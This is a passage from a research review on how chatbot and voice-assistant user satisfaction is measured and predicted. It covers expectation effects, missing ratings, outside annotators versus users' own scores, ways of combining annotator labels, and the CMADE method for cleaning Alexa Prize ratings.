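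The study measured agreeableness with only two questions, which were rather inconsistent with each other. It may therefore have underestimated the effect of agreeableness, because noise in measuring a trait weakens its apparent link to other variables. The extraversion result may also reflect the small sample. *Sounding Board* (2018), which describes a social chatbot for Alexa, found a significant association between extraversion and ratings (0.199), in the same direction as the estimate from Papangelis and colleagues.

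The people who accepted the story gave higher ratings, perhaps because they already differed from those who declined. Papangelis and colleagues think that agreeable users are more likely to accept a story and to give a high score. But the story was also the personality test, so there is no measure of agreeableness for the 228 users who declined. Users who were already enjoying the conversation may also have been more willing to hear a story.

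The story may also have lowered users' expectations, because it followed a fixed script whatever they answered, and so made the rest of the conversation look better. This would not by itself explain why agreeableness predicted ratings, because all 195 users in that analysis had accepted the story. To test whether the story itself raises ratings, researchers could offer it to a random half of users and compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't.

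Finally, agreeable users may really have had better conversations, because a cooperative person compensates for a chatbot's weaknesses. The researchers consider it more likely that agreeable people simply give higher scores, but they had not yet reviewed the conversations to check.

### Expectation-disconfirmation theory

Richard Oliver's expectation-disconfirmation theory, published in 1980, came from consumer research. *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2023), a review that calls it expectation-confirmation theory, describes a process in which a person forms an expectation of a product, perceives how it performs, and compares the two. In this account, the expectation can influence the perception, and satisfaction depends on both the expectation and the result of the comparison.

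A simple way to write this is

$$\hat{P} = P + \lambda(E - P), \qquad S = \hat{P} + c\,(\hat{P} - E)$$

where $P$ is the actual performance, $E$ the expectation, $\hat{P}$ the perceived performance and $S$ the satisfaction. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how far the expectation pulls perception towards itself, and $c$ is how much a pleasant or unpleasant surprise matters. Raising the expectation by one point changes satisfaction by $\lambda - c(1-\lambda)$, which can be positive or negative.

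Suppose an assistant performs at 4, Ana expected 3, Ben expected 5, and $c$ is 0.5. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, Ana's satisfaction is 4.2 and Ben's is 3.8. The higher expectation lowers the score, which psychologists call contrast. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, Ana's satisfaction is 3.75 and Ben's is 4.25, because Ben largely sees what he expected to see, which is called assimilation. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether a demanding user will give lower ratings, so researchers have to test it.

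Early evidence about assistants came from interviews. For *Like Having a Really bad PA*, Luger and Sellen (2016) interviewed 14 users of voice assistants, years before chatbots based on large language models became common. Some users had discovered joke commands that made the assistant seem cleverer than it was, and were disappointed when they reached its limits. After repeated failures, users kept to simple tasks. Such interviews suggest that expectations matter but can't measure how much.

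Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) set participants' expectations in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* by telling them that a travel-planning bot was "modeled after" a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant. A control group got no description. People hired for the study secretly played the bot, without knowing which description a participant had read. The first experiment had 140 participants, who answered questions before and after planning a trip. All scores are on a scale from 1 to 5.

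| Measure | Toddler or teenager | Executive or professional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to keep using the bot | 4.25 | 3.42 |

People who expected less gave higher scores afterwards, which supports contrast. Khadpe and colleagues explain that users forgive fewer mistakes in a bot they expect to be competent. But both groups found the bot more usable than they had expected, by 1.61 points among those who expected less and 0.48 points among those who expected more. The lower score among those who expected more may therefore reflect a smaller pleasant surprise rather than disappointment.

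Expectations of warmth had a different effect. Participants who read a warm description of the bot, such as the toddler, wrote more (101 words on average against 82) and were more willing to cooperate with it (4.23 against 3.85). These results partly support assimilation, but the participants did not rate the bot as significantly warmer afterwards.

A second experiment varied the expected competence in smaller steps. The intention to keep using the bot was 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for a young student, 3.45 for a recent graduate and 3.35 for the trained professional. The formula above predicts an even decline, but most of the drop was between the toddler and the young student.

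The first experiment is also relevant to estimators that use only the transcript. Khadpe and colleagues counted words in dozens of categories, such as positive emotion and references to oneself, and found no significant differences between the conditions. Yet usability ratings differed by 0.44 points depending on which competence level participants had been led to expect. An estimator relying on those word counts would have had little basis for predicting different scores for the two groups unless it also had a record of what each participant had read.

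The participants rated usability and future use rather than satisfaction. Because the person behind the bot performed well, the experiment cannot show how expectations affect ratings of a poor assistant. It also took place before ChatGPT, so the participants' initial expectations are out of date, even if people still respond to surprise in the same way.

Liu, Karimnazarov and White (2025) found a much weaker relationship in *Trapped by Expectations*, a study of ChatGPT. They gave 450 crowdworkers tasks such as ranking three diets. Before the chat, participants said how well they expected ChatGPT to handle 18 kinds of request. After each response, they marked whether it had exceeded, met or fallen short of their expectations, and at the end they rated their satisfaction.

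The share of responses that exceeded expectations had a Spearman correlation of only 0.169 with satisfaction, accounting for about 3% of the variance in ranks. The correlation was 0.142 for the share that at least met expectations and −0.143 for the share that fell short. These correlations are small for a theory in which satisfaction depends mainly on how responses compare with expectations.

The low figures may partly come from how the study measured the comparison. A three-way answer doesn't show how large the surprise was. The percentages also give every response equal weight, although a user may care mostly about the one that completed the task. Finally, the correlations relate satisfaction to the judgments users made during the chat, not to the expectations recorded beforehand.

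Asking about expectations only after the conversation creates other problems. *From Dyads to Groups* (2026), a study of emotional support from AI systems, asked participants how far they agreed that the support "was exactly what I expected." Someone who got far more support than expected and someone who got far less should both disagree, so the answer doesn't distinguish between them. People may also remember their expectations differently once they know how the conversation went.

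In *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026), an AI representative either made small talk about the flu season or went straight to the transaction. The small talk reduced customer satisfaction. The proposed explanation is that it violated customers' expectations of an AI, which made the interaction feel awkward. But the experiment varied only the AI's behaviour, not customers' expectations, so they might have disliked the small talk for other reasons, such as the time it took.

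### Prior experience and domain knowledge

Experience with assistants might make users more demanding or give them more realistic expectations. In Liu and colleagues' study, frequent ChatGPT users reported that a response had met or exceeded their expectations more often than inexperienced users did, which fits the second possibility.

But the frequent users also wrote different prompts. Their first prompts followed the wording of the task less closely, with a median similarity of 0.36, compared with 0.72 for people who had never or only occasionally used ChatGPT. They may have got better responses as a result. People who disliked ChatGPT also had more reason to stop using it, which would leave fewer of them among the frequent users. The study can't separate these explanations from a difference in standards.

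Manzoor, Cai and Jannach (2023), in *Factors Influencing the Perceived Meaningfulness of System Responses in Conversational Recommendation*, found some evidence that people with chatbot experience have higher standards. They had 90 crowdworkers rate how meaningful two systems' responses were in conversations about films. Experience with chatbots had no significant effect on the scores by itself (a coefficient of 0.094), but it changed how the number of films named in a response affected them. According to the researchers, experienced people gave higher scores to responses that named more films, while the pattern for everyone else was unclear. They conclude that experienced users expect more informative responses.

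The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The coefficient for the combination of experience and informativeness is −0.482, which fits the researchers' interpretation only if they coded experienced people with the lower number. The crowdworkers also rated other people's conversations, so the study provides little direct evidence about users' satisfaction with their own.

Domain knowledge had a small positive effect, with a coefficient of 0.062. It was apparently measured by how often participants watched films, on a five-point scale, so ratings at the two ends of the scale would differ by about a quarter of a point. The researchers describe a model that allows for differences between participants, but the reported output lists two groups of 801 ratings, which matches the two systems rather than the 90 participants. If the model treated each person's nine pairs of ratings as independent,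 it overstated the statistical significance of personal characteristics, including domain knowledge.

### Who chooses to rate

Of the 760 users in the Amazon study, 453 gave no rating. The rest gave an average rating of 3.48. The average for all 760 could be anywhere from 2.0, if every missing rating were a 1, to 4.4, if every one were a 5.

Part of this uncertainty arises because users who accepted the story were more likely to rate, so they are overrepresented. Weighting accepters and decliners by their actual shares of the 760 users corrects for this and changes the average only from 3.48 to 3.44. The correction assumes that, within each group, users who didn't rate would have given the same average score as those who did, which can't be checked from the ratings.

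The harm from missing ratings depends on why they are missing. If users skip ratings at random, the company gets fewer ratings but no bias. If satisfaction affects whether users rate, the ratings are biased. Suppose an assistant has 600 good conversations, which users would score 4.5 on average, and 400 bad ones, which they would score 2. The true average is 3.5. If users rate 20% of the good conversations and 10% of the bad ones, the company receives 120 good ratings and 40 bad ones. These ratings average about 3.9, and bad conversations make up 25% of the rated data instead of 40%. An estimator trained on these ratings will tend to predict too few bad conversations.

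Weighting can correct this if the company knows how likely each kind of conversation was to get a rating. Counting each good rating five times and each bad one ten times restores the original 600 and 400. The company's logs must contain signs of a bad conversation, such as repeated requests, that account for the difference in response rates. If two conversations look the same in the logs but only the happier user rates, weighting based on the logs won't help.

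Weighting also fails when some users have no chance to rate. Park and colleagues point out that Alexa cannot ask for feedback when a user interrupts or tells it to stop, and both are strongly linked to dissatisfaction. Of 7,447 requests for feedback, 36.5% did not get a yes or no, most often because the user stayed silent. Annotators judged that most of these silent users had had a satisfying experience. Missing ratings therefore need different treatment depending on whether the user stayed silent after the question or interrupted before Alexa could ask it.

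Park and colleagues filled the gaps with labels from outside annotators. Their test data included these labels in proportion to how often each kind of gap occurs in real traffic. To assess a new turn, their system uses the user's own answer if there is one. If there isn't, it uses the model trained on users' answers, as long as that model covers the request and its confidence is high. Otherwise, it uses the model trained on annotators' labels. This method covers all turns, but for users who interrupt, it depends on annotators correctly guessing how those users felt.

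Response rates vary widely between settings. Users rated 43% of the 160,210 conversations of at least three turns with Sounding Board in one month of 2017, whereas the Amazon chatbot described by Zhao and colleagues received a rating for only about 3% of questions. A higher rate leaves less room for bias but doesn't rule it out, and people who stop using an assistant are missing from later data whatever the rate. Khadpe and colleagues found that expectations can also affect who starts. In a third experiment, 80 people who only read a description were much more interested in trying a competent-sounding bot (2.95) than one described as a toddler or teenager (1.50). The descriptions that led to the best ratings would therefore have attracted the fewest users.

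Selective rating can look like severity when an estimator is fitted to individual users. Suppose two users, Ana and Dev, would both score the same five conversations 5, 5, 4, 2 and 2. Ana rates all five and averages 3.6. Dev rates only the last two and averages 2. A correction that treats the difference as severity would add 1.6 points to Dev's scores, turning his 2s into 3.6s. That would put both scores above the usual cut-off for dissatisfaction, although he uses the scale exactly as Ana does.

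### Early attempts to predict satisfaction during a dialogue

Ratings are even harder to collect after every turn. In *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2013) explain that rating each exchange makes a phone call longer and more expensive, and most callers want a quick answer. Researchers at the time often used other people's ratings instead, even when they were interested in differences between users.

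*Issues in Predicting User Satisfaction Transitions in Dialogues* (Higashinaka, Minami and colleagues, 2010) examined how individual differences in ratings affect the chances of building one prediction model for all users. According to Ultes and colleagues, the ratings came from two expert raters who scored qualities such as smoothness and closeness from 1 to 7. Any individual differences in these data are therefore between the two experts, not between the users. Averaged over the seven possible scores, the models were right in at most 20 to 24% of cases, compared with 14% for guessing.

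A companion paper, *Modeling User Satisfaction Transitions in Dialogues from Overall Ratings* (2010), used conversations about animals between a chatbot and its users. One annotator read them and gave the scores she thought she would have given as the user. The researchers described each utterance by its function, such as a greeting or a question, and trained a separate statistical model for each overall score on the conversations that had received it. For a new conversation, a combined model matched each utterance to the score whose pattern fit it best. Even a comparison model trained directly on the annotator's utterance scores was right only 22 to 23% of the time by the same measure.

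There was only one rater, so differences between raters cannot explain those errors. The annotator may have been inconsistent, or the functions of the utterances may have contained too little information about satisfaction. Later models use the full text and are much more capable, but their errors are not all due to differences between users either. Higashinaka and colleagues left testing their models on other raters to future work, since satisfaction ratings "may differ greatly among individuals."

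## When outside annotators stand in for users

Many satisfaction estimators are trained on scores from paid outside annotators, who read or listen to recorded conversations and guess how satisfied the user was. Annotators can score every turn without interrupting the user, and they can score old conversations whose users can no longer be reached. Several annotators can also score the same conversation, which helps separate its quality from any one rater's severity.

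However, annotators' scores measure something different from users' own ratings. Ana's rating of her conversation reflects her preferences, expectations and severity, whereas an annotator's score mixes the annotator's own with a guess at hers. An estimator trained on these scores predicts what annotators think. If researchers also test it on annotators' scores, it can do well even if no one has compared its predictions with users' ratings. *Rethinking Response Evaluation from Interlocutor's Eye for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2024) criticises chatbot evaluation methods on these grounds.

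A paper's wording can make this substitution hard to notice. In *Understanding and Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Recommender Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2023) conclude that the concept of satisfaction "varies per user". However, crowdworkers gave the ratings, and a footnote extends "users" to external assessors. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* uses "human satisfaction" for scores that a language model assigned and people then reviewed.

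### The USS dataset

*Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduces User Satisfaction Simulation (USS), a dataset of annotators' scores for 6,800 dialogues from five existing collections. Nearly half are real customer-service conversations from a Chinese e-commerce company, and the rest are English dialogues about topics such as reservations and films. The researchers kept only conversations in which a classifier detected a negative emotion such as anger or sadness.

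Forty annotators scored each turn and each dialogue as a whole from 1 to 5. They scored each turn before reading the user's next message, so they couldn't rely on thanks or complaints in it. At least three people scored each dialogue, and a fourth checked it if the three all gave different scores. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers combined several scores into one label.

The annotators agreed moderately, with a score of 0.574 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The researchers had removed the results of annotators who were inconsistent with the others. This filters out careless work, but it would also exclude someone like Carla, who ranks conversations differently for reasons of her own.

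The written scale also includes an assumption about what users want. A 4 means the system satisfied the request but gave more information than the user asked for, or took extra turns. A user who was glad of the extra information would give a 5, but an annotator following the instructions could not.

About 83% of the USS scores are 3s, meaning "normal". Wang and colleagues count 3 or lower as dissatisfied. By that rule, 92% of the USS scores would be dissatisfied, compared with 16% of the turns that Wang's users rated. Sun and colleagues count only scores below 3, which gives 9% for USS. USS and Wang's data cover different systems, so who did the rating can't explain the whole difference. But a cut-off chosen for one set of ratings may be useless for another.

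### How closely outsiders match users

Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas (2019) report the most favourable result for outside annotators in *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*. They asked eight people to reach 30 set goals with Alexa. For half of the goals, the users rated each response by itself. Three annotators listened to the recordings and scored 950 turns using the Response Quality scheme, whose definitions USS later adopted almost word for word. The annotators' average scores correlated at 0.76 with the users' ratings.

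For the other goals, users rated the interaction so far. Three different annotators did the same under an older scheme, Interaction Quality, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.32 with the users' ratings. These annotators also agreed with each other far less than the Response Quality annotators did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.20 compared with 0.94. Rating a single response is apparently easier than rating the interaction so far, for both users and annotators.

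A correlation of 0.76 means that the annotators' scores account for about 58% of the variance in the users' ratings. The conditions favoured agreement, because the researchers had set the goals and a voice assistant often either carries out a command or fails to. Annotators also heard what the user did next and were told to take frustration or rephrasing into account. A correlation can't show whether the annotators were stricter than the users.

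Ultes and colleagues found a somewhat weaker match for a telephone service that gives bus times. In a laboratory, 38 people made 128 calls and rated the service after each exchange. Experts, who were advanced students of computer science and engineering, later rated the recordings. The two sets of scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 and a weighted kappa of 0.5. Some of that agreement was automatic, because every call started with a rating of 5.

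The researchers also tested whether a model trained on the experts' scores could predict the users' scores. These are the results for their best method. Average recall is the share of turns the model got exactly right, calculated for each of the five scores and then averaged, so guessing gives 0.20.

| Learned from | Tested on | Average recall | Weighted kappa | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Users | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
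| Experts | Users | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Experts | Experts | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

The model trained on experts' ratings ranked the users' scores almost as well as the model trained on users' ratings, but it predicted the exact score much less often. This would happen if experts and users largely agreed on which turns were better but placed them at different points on the scale. Ultes and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that some scores were more common than others in the data.

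They nevertheless recommend expert ratings in general, partly because models predict them more accurately. But that advantage appears only in the last row, where experts also supplied the test scores. Developers would see a correlation of 0.79 and could easily mistake it for success with users, for whom the correlation was 0.59.

In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2024), 51 users put their own questions to 25 people who played the assistant and searched the web for answers. Over 45 days, this produced 1,131 conversations, which the users scored from 0 to 4. Nine annotators, working in groups of three, then scored conversations while trying to put themselves in the user's position.

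The match with the user's overall score depended on whether the three annotators agreed with each other.

| Annotators' scores | User gave the majority's score | Same, with 3 and 4 merged |
|---|---|---|
| All three the same | 62% | 91% |
| Two the same, one different | 48% | 68% |

Annotators were good at telling a satisfactory conversation from a poor one when they all agreed, but much worse at telling "satisfied" from "highly satisfied". When they split two to one, the user's rating matched the lone annotator's 37% of the time, or 22% if the top two scores are counted as one.

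The annotators' initial agreement on whole conversations was below chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of −0.13, although in more than 85% of cases all three gave the same score or one differed by a single point. Fleiss' kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as complete disagreement. The annotators then reconsidered disputed conversations alone, looked at each other's scores, and met to discuss them. This raised kappa to 0.96 but brought the annotators little closer to the users, as the share of scores that exactly matched the user's rose only from 33% to 35%. These percentages probably cover only the most disputed conversations, because they are too low to fit the table above.

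Differences in how harshly users rate can't account for all of this. In another test, Chu and colleagues took pairs of conversations by the same user, one satisfactory and one not, and tried to identify the better one from the turn scores. They succeeded 65% of the time with the annotators' median scores and 86% with the user's own, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The comparison somewhat favors the users' scores, since users rated each conversation as a whole right after rating its turns.

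The researchers also examined 33 conversations where the user's and annotators' scores differed by at least two points. In 29 of them, the user gave the lower score. Eight of these users complained that responses were too short and three that they were too long. Others mentioned slow replies, an aggressive tone or outdated information. Large disagreements mostly came from dissatisfaction that the annotators had missed, and an estimator trained on their labels is likely to miss it too.

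### What annotators need to see

Annotators might judge responses more as users do if they had more information. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) varied how much of a film-recommendation dialogue crowdworkers could read before judging a response. One group judged whether the response was relevant to the request. Another group, which also saw the user's next message, judged whether the response was useful to the user. The table gives the average kappa across pairs of annotators.

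| Earlier messages shown | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Some | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Siro and colleagues found that annotators who saw no earlier messages gave more positive ratings, apparently because they had no evidence that anything was wrong. More context increased agreement about relevance, but the full dialogue reduced agreement about usefulness. The researchers think the full dialogue made the user's needs more ambiguous. They had no ratings from the original users, so they could measure whether annotators agreed with each other but not whether they were right.

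The user's next message is especially informative. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) had one group of crowdworkers judge 100 responses with that message and another group judge them without it. If a user replies "I have already watched that", the recommendation was of little use, even if it was relevant. Crowdworkers who saw the next message gave significantly different usefulness ratings from those who did not, and agreed more with each other when the original request was vague or complicated.

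An estimator that works during a live conversation has to predict satisfaction before the user's next message arrives. Its training labels can still take that message into account, because annotators work from finished conversations. USS annotators were not shown the next message, so they had the same information as such an estimator but lacked the best available evidence of how the user felt.

A language model judging responses is also an outsider. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected complaints from real conversations and had models revise the responses, once with the complaint and once without it. A judge then compared the revisions without seeing the complaint. When only the revision that used the complaint fixed the problem, the judge preferred it 34% of the time if a large model had written both revisions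 and 54% of the time if a small one had.

Those two figures are uncertain because a language model also decided whether the problem was fixed, and its decisions agreed only weakly with human checks (a kappa of 0.24). In a second experiment, the researchers put known errors into good responses. The model's decisions then largely agreed with human checks (a kappa of 0.81), and the judge chose correctly 55% and 81% of the time. However, the researchers had excluded complaints that would apply only to some users, such as a request that a pasta recipe be vegan, which an outsider is even less likely to anticipate.

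### Combining several annotators' scores

Annotators often disagree about how a user felt. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of annotators judged whether the user would find one of two dialogues more satisfying or both about the same. The two annotators in a pair agreed 47% of the time (a kappa of only 0.19). Researchers who want one label per conversation must decide how to handle these disagreements.

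Suppose five annotators score four possible answers to the question about the last train home from Porto. Annotators 1 and 2 like detail, while 4 and 5 want a quick answer.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Majority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The time and the platform | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| A full timetable with every connection | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.8 |
| The time, but only for weekdays | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.8 |
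| The time and nothing else | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 |

A majority label discards the two 1s and makes the full timetable look as good as the answer that everybody liked. Averaging counts the 1s, but it gives the timetable a 2.8, which no annotator came close to giving it, and makes it look the same as the weekday answer, which nobody liked much.

Averaging annotators' scores makes sense when measuring shared quality, because it reduces the effect of each annotator's severity, preferences and mistakes. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) asked crowdworkers to rate 200 film dialogues from the point of view of the person seeking a film. A single satisfaction score had a reliability of 0.30, and the average of about five had a reliability of 0.69. These figures imply that reaching 0.8 would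 take ten annotators. Reliability here measures how consistent the average would be across different groups of annotators, and it was calculated without ratings from the original film seekers.

A third option is to keep the full distribution of scores. The estimator then predicts a probability $q_k$ for each score $k$, and training minimises

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k \log q_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of annotators who gave that score. For the full timetable, the best prediction is a 40% chance of a 1 and a 60% chance of a 4. With a majority label, training would push the probability of a 4 towards 100%. The drawback is that a few annotators give only a rough distribution. If 40% of all possible annotators would score the timetable 1, a random group of five would contain none of them about 8% of the time.

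The distribution is also identical for the full timetable and the bare time, although the two answers please different people. Telling them apart requires a record of who gave each score. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, use such records to train a model with one output per annotator. All the outputs share a network $h$ that converts the text $x_i$ into a list of numbers, and each annotator $j$ has a small output layer $f_j$ that turns those numbers into a predicted label. Training minimises

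$$\sum_i \sum_{j \in A_i} \ell\big(f_j(h(x_i)),\, y_{ij}\big)$$

where $A_i$ is the set of annotators who labelled text $i$, $y_{ij}$ is the label that annotator $j$ gave, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. Annotators need not label every text, because missing labels add nothing to the sum.

Davani and colleagues trained models to predict each annotator's labels on seven yes-or-no tasks, detecting hate speech and six emotions. Taking the majority of the predicted labels worked at least as well as training on majority labels. The spread of the predictions also matched the annotators' disagreement better than conventional uncertainty estimates did. Hashemi and colleagues' model for predicting dialogue ratings likewise has some parameters specific to each judge.

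A model with a separate output for each annotator needs enough scores from each one. The 40 USS annotators scored about 510 dialogues each on average, while the crowdworkers in Müller and colleagues' study scored ten each. Even with plenty of data, the model learns only the annotators' habits and tastes, and it has no output for Ana unless she rated some of the conversations.

The choice of label also affects how good an estimator appears. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators labeled each turn, and all five agreed on about a quarter of them. An LLM judge using a rating scale matched the most common human label 63% of the time on those turns, but only 34% when no more than two annotators agreed. Researchers who drop disputed conversations from a test set will therefore report better results without improving the estimator.

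### The case for expert labels

Experts can find faults that users overlook. If the assistant confidently gives Ana the wrong train time, she may rate the response 5 and only discover the error at the station. An expert who checks the timetable will mark the response down. The expert's score is more useful to an engineer who wants to repair the assistant, but it is a poor estimate of how satisfied Ana was when she rated the response.

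Training can also make annotators more consistent, though this depends on what they judge. When Bodigutla and colleagues gave the Response Quality scheme to three novices, their ratings correlated with each other at 0.75, compared with 0.94 for the original annotators. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, two experts rated responses on three qualities and agreed well on Soothe (a kappa of 0.80) but much less on Endorse (0.40, 95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64).

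The main objection is that experts, too, have to guess the user's goal and standards. An expert may accept a Porto plan without prices as a reasonable start, not knowing that Ben has exactly €300 and needed the prices first. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers, a simulated user who knew the full request separated successful results from failed ones better than outside raters did. However, the simulated user was an AI model, and the test measured task success, which is easier to define than satisfaction.

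Adding annotators doesn't solve this problem. The invented variances used earlier to illustrate reliability were 0.5 for shared quality, 0.25 for severity, and 0.5 for preference and chance together. If users and annotators vary in the same way, one annotator's scores correlate at 0.40 with the users' own, and the average of three annotators correlates at 0.52. The average of an unlimited number would measure shared quality perfectly, but its correlation with users' scores would be only $\sqrt{0.5/1.25}$, or 0.63. A higher correlation requires information about the individual user.

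## Treating disagreement as noise: cleaned ratings and pairwise comparisons

When people give different scores to similar conversations, researchers can treat the differences as information about the people or as errors. Treating them as errors is simpler, because one estimator can serve everybody once the ratings are clean. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020) took this approach in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*. Their language model is now out of date, but researchers still filter ratings and ask people to choose between two responses for much the same reasons.

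### Skewed ratings from the Alexa Prize

The data came from Gunrock, the chatbot that won Amazon's Alexa Prize competition in 2018. Liang and colleagues selected 3,608 ten-turn conversations about films. At the end of each conversation, the chatbot asked the user to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to talk to it again.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations | 10.7% | 11.2% | 15.7% | 18.4% | 44.0% |

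Online review scores often have a similar distribution. When so many ratings are 5s, the scale can hardly distinguish a good conversation from an excellent one. Liang and colleagues cite internal Amazon studies in which users gave several conversations the same score but could still rank them clearly.

An expert then reviewed 50 of the five-star conversations and gave 27 of them a lower score. This is weak evidence that the users were wrong, because anyone who disagrees with a 5 has to score lower. The expert may also have been stricter than the users.

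A larger check used about 400 pairs of conversations. For each pair, two researchers judged which conversation would have made them more likely to come back if they had been the user. They agreed well (kappa 0.83), and the team dropped the pairs they couldn't decide. The table shows how often the researchers preferred the conversation with the lower user score.

| Gap between the two users' scores | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points |
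|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts preferred the lower-rated one | 45% | 38.3% | 22.0% | 15.7% |

When users' ratings differed by one point, the experts agreed with the users at close to the 50% rate expected from guessing. Across all pairs, the experts contradicted the users roughly a third of the time, and Liang and colleagues concluded that the ratings were very noisy.

But ordinary differences between people would produce a rate not much lower than a third. If scores are normally distributed with the invented variances used earlier, and an expert judges shared quality perfectly, two users' scores would still contradict the expert in 28% of pairs, or 25% if users did not differ in severity.

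### How CMADE cleans the ratings

Liang and colleagues built a model called CMADE (Comparison Model for Automatic Dialog Evaluation) to learn from these ratings. They trained it in four steps:

1. They made two corrupted copies of each conversation, one with a random user utterance swapped in and one with a random chatbot utterance. BERT, a language model from 2018 that converts text into lists of numbers, learned to tell the original from the copies. This step uses no ratings. Its purpose is to give similar numbers to conversations that flow in similar ways.
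2. They replaced each rating with the average rating of the 50 most similar conversations. The model then learned to predict which of two conversations had the higher average.
3. They calculated how much each original rating helped to predict the experts' choices on 200 pairs, and deleted the ratings that made the predictions worse.
4. They trained the model further on random pairs of the remaining conversations, and treated the one with the higher original rating as better. They skipped ties.

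The finished model gives each conversation $i$ a number $o_i$ and turns the difference between two numbers into a probability:

$$P(i \text{ is better than } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(o_i - o_j)}}$$

A difference of 1 gives a probability of 73%.

The averaging in step 2 removes most of the effect of severity without needing a record of who gave which rating. If severity has a standard deviation of half a point, its standard deviation in an average over 50 different users is 0.07 points. Averaging also removes most of the differences between users' preferences, because the method assumes that similar conversations give everyone a similar experience.

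Step 3 uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In data Shapley, the players are items of training data and the winnings are the model's performance. A rating's value is the average change in performance from adding it to the training data, taken over every order in which the ratings could be added.

Suppose a model is right 50% of the time with no ratings, 70% with only Ana's, 45% with only Ben's and 60% with both. If Ana's rating is added first, accuracy rises 20 points, then falls 10 when Ben's is added. If Ben's is added first, accuracy falls 5 points, then rises 15 when Ana's is added. Each rating's Shapley value is its average effect across the two orders, which is 17.5 points for Ana's and −7.5 for Ben's, so CMADE would delete Ben's. The two values add up to 10 points, the improvement from using both ratings.

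For $N$ ratings, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{S} \binom{N-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $S$ runs over every set of ratings that leaves out rating $i$, and $v(S)$ is the performance after training on $S$. Training BERT on every possible set would be impossible. For this step, Liang and colleagues therefore used a simpler model that predicts a conversation's rating from the 50 most similar ones. An exact shortcut exists for that model, and the calculation took less than five seconds.

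They tested CMADE and several simpler methods on 203 other pairs that the experts had labelled.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Predict the score as one of five classes | 0.581 |
| Predict the score by regression | 0.640 |
| Train on pairs, without cleaning | 0.730 |
| The same, with the 200 expert-labelled pairs added | 0.749 |
| CMADE without the Shapley step | 0.837 |
| Full CMADE | 0.892 |

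Most of the improvement over plain pairwise training came from the first two steps, which use no expert labels. The Shapley step added 5.5 percentage points, or about 11 of the 203 pairs. It also depends on the earlier steps. Without them, deleting ratings gave an accuracy of 0.714, slightly worse than not cleaning.

The same two experts labelled the pairs for cleaning and the pairs for testing, so these accuracies measure agreement with them, not with users.

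### Careless users and lenient users

Under CMADE's definition of performance, a rating helps if it raises the prediction for the conversation that the experts preferred or lowers the prediction for the one they rejected. If a conversation with rating $y$ is among the 50 most similar to the preferred one and far from the rejected one, the formula gives roughly $(y - \bar{y})/50$, where $\bar{y}$ is a weighted average of the ratings of less similar conversations. The sign flips for a conversation that resembles the rejected one.

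The average rating in the Gunrock data is 3.74. If $\bar{y}$ is close to that, Ana's 4 for a conversation similar to the experts' favourite has a small positive value, while Ben's 3 for the same conversation has a negative one. The method adds up such values over all 200 pairs, so it will tend to delete strict users' scores for conversations that experts like and lenient users' scores for conversations that experts dislike. A careless user's score can get a negative value in the same way, and the method can't separate carelessness from strictness or leniency.

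Liang and colleagues give an example of a rating of 5 that the Shapley step identified as noise. The user wanted to talk about the Harry Potter films, but the chatbot didn't recognise the title and changed the subject to superheroes. The user said "super man", the chatbot asked for the title again, and the user replied, "stop i gotta go".

A 5 from a user who told Alexa to stop may well be careless, since Park and colleagues found that telling Alexa to stop is strongly linked to dissatisfaction. However, users were rating how likely they were to talk to the chatbot again. Someone who has to leave can honestly answer 5, and so can a lenient user who found the misunderstandings funny. Amazon could check whether users whose 5s the method deleted returned as often as other users who gave a 5. If they did, the deleted ratings were probably accurate answers to the question.

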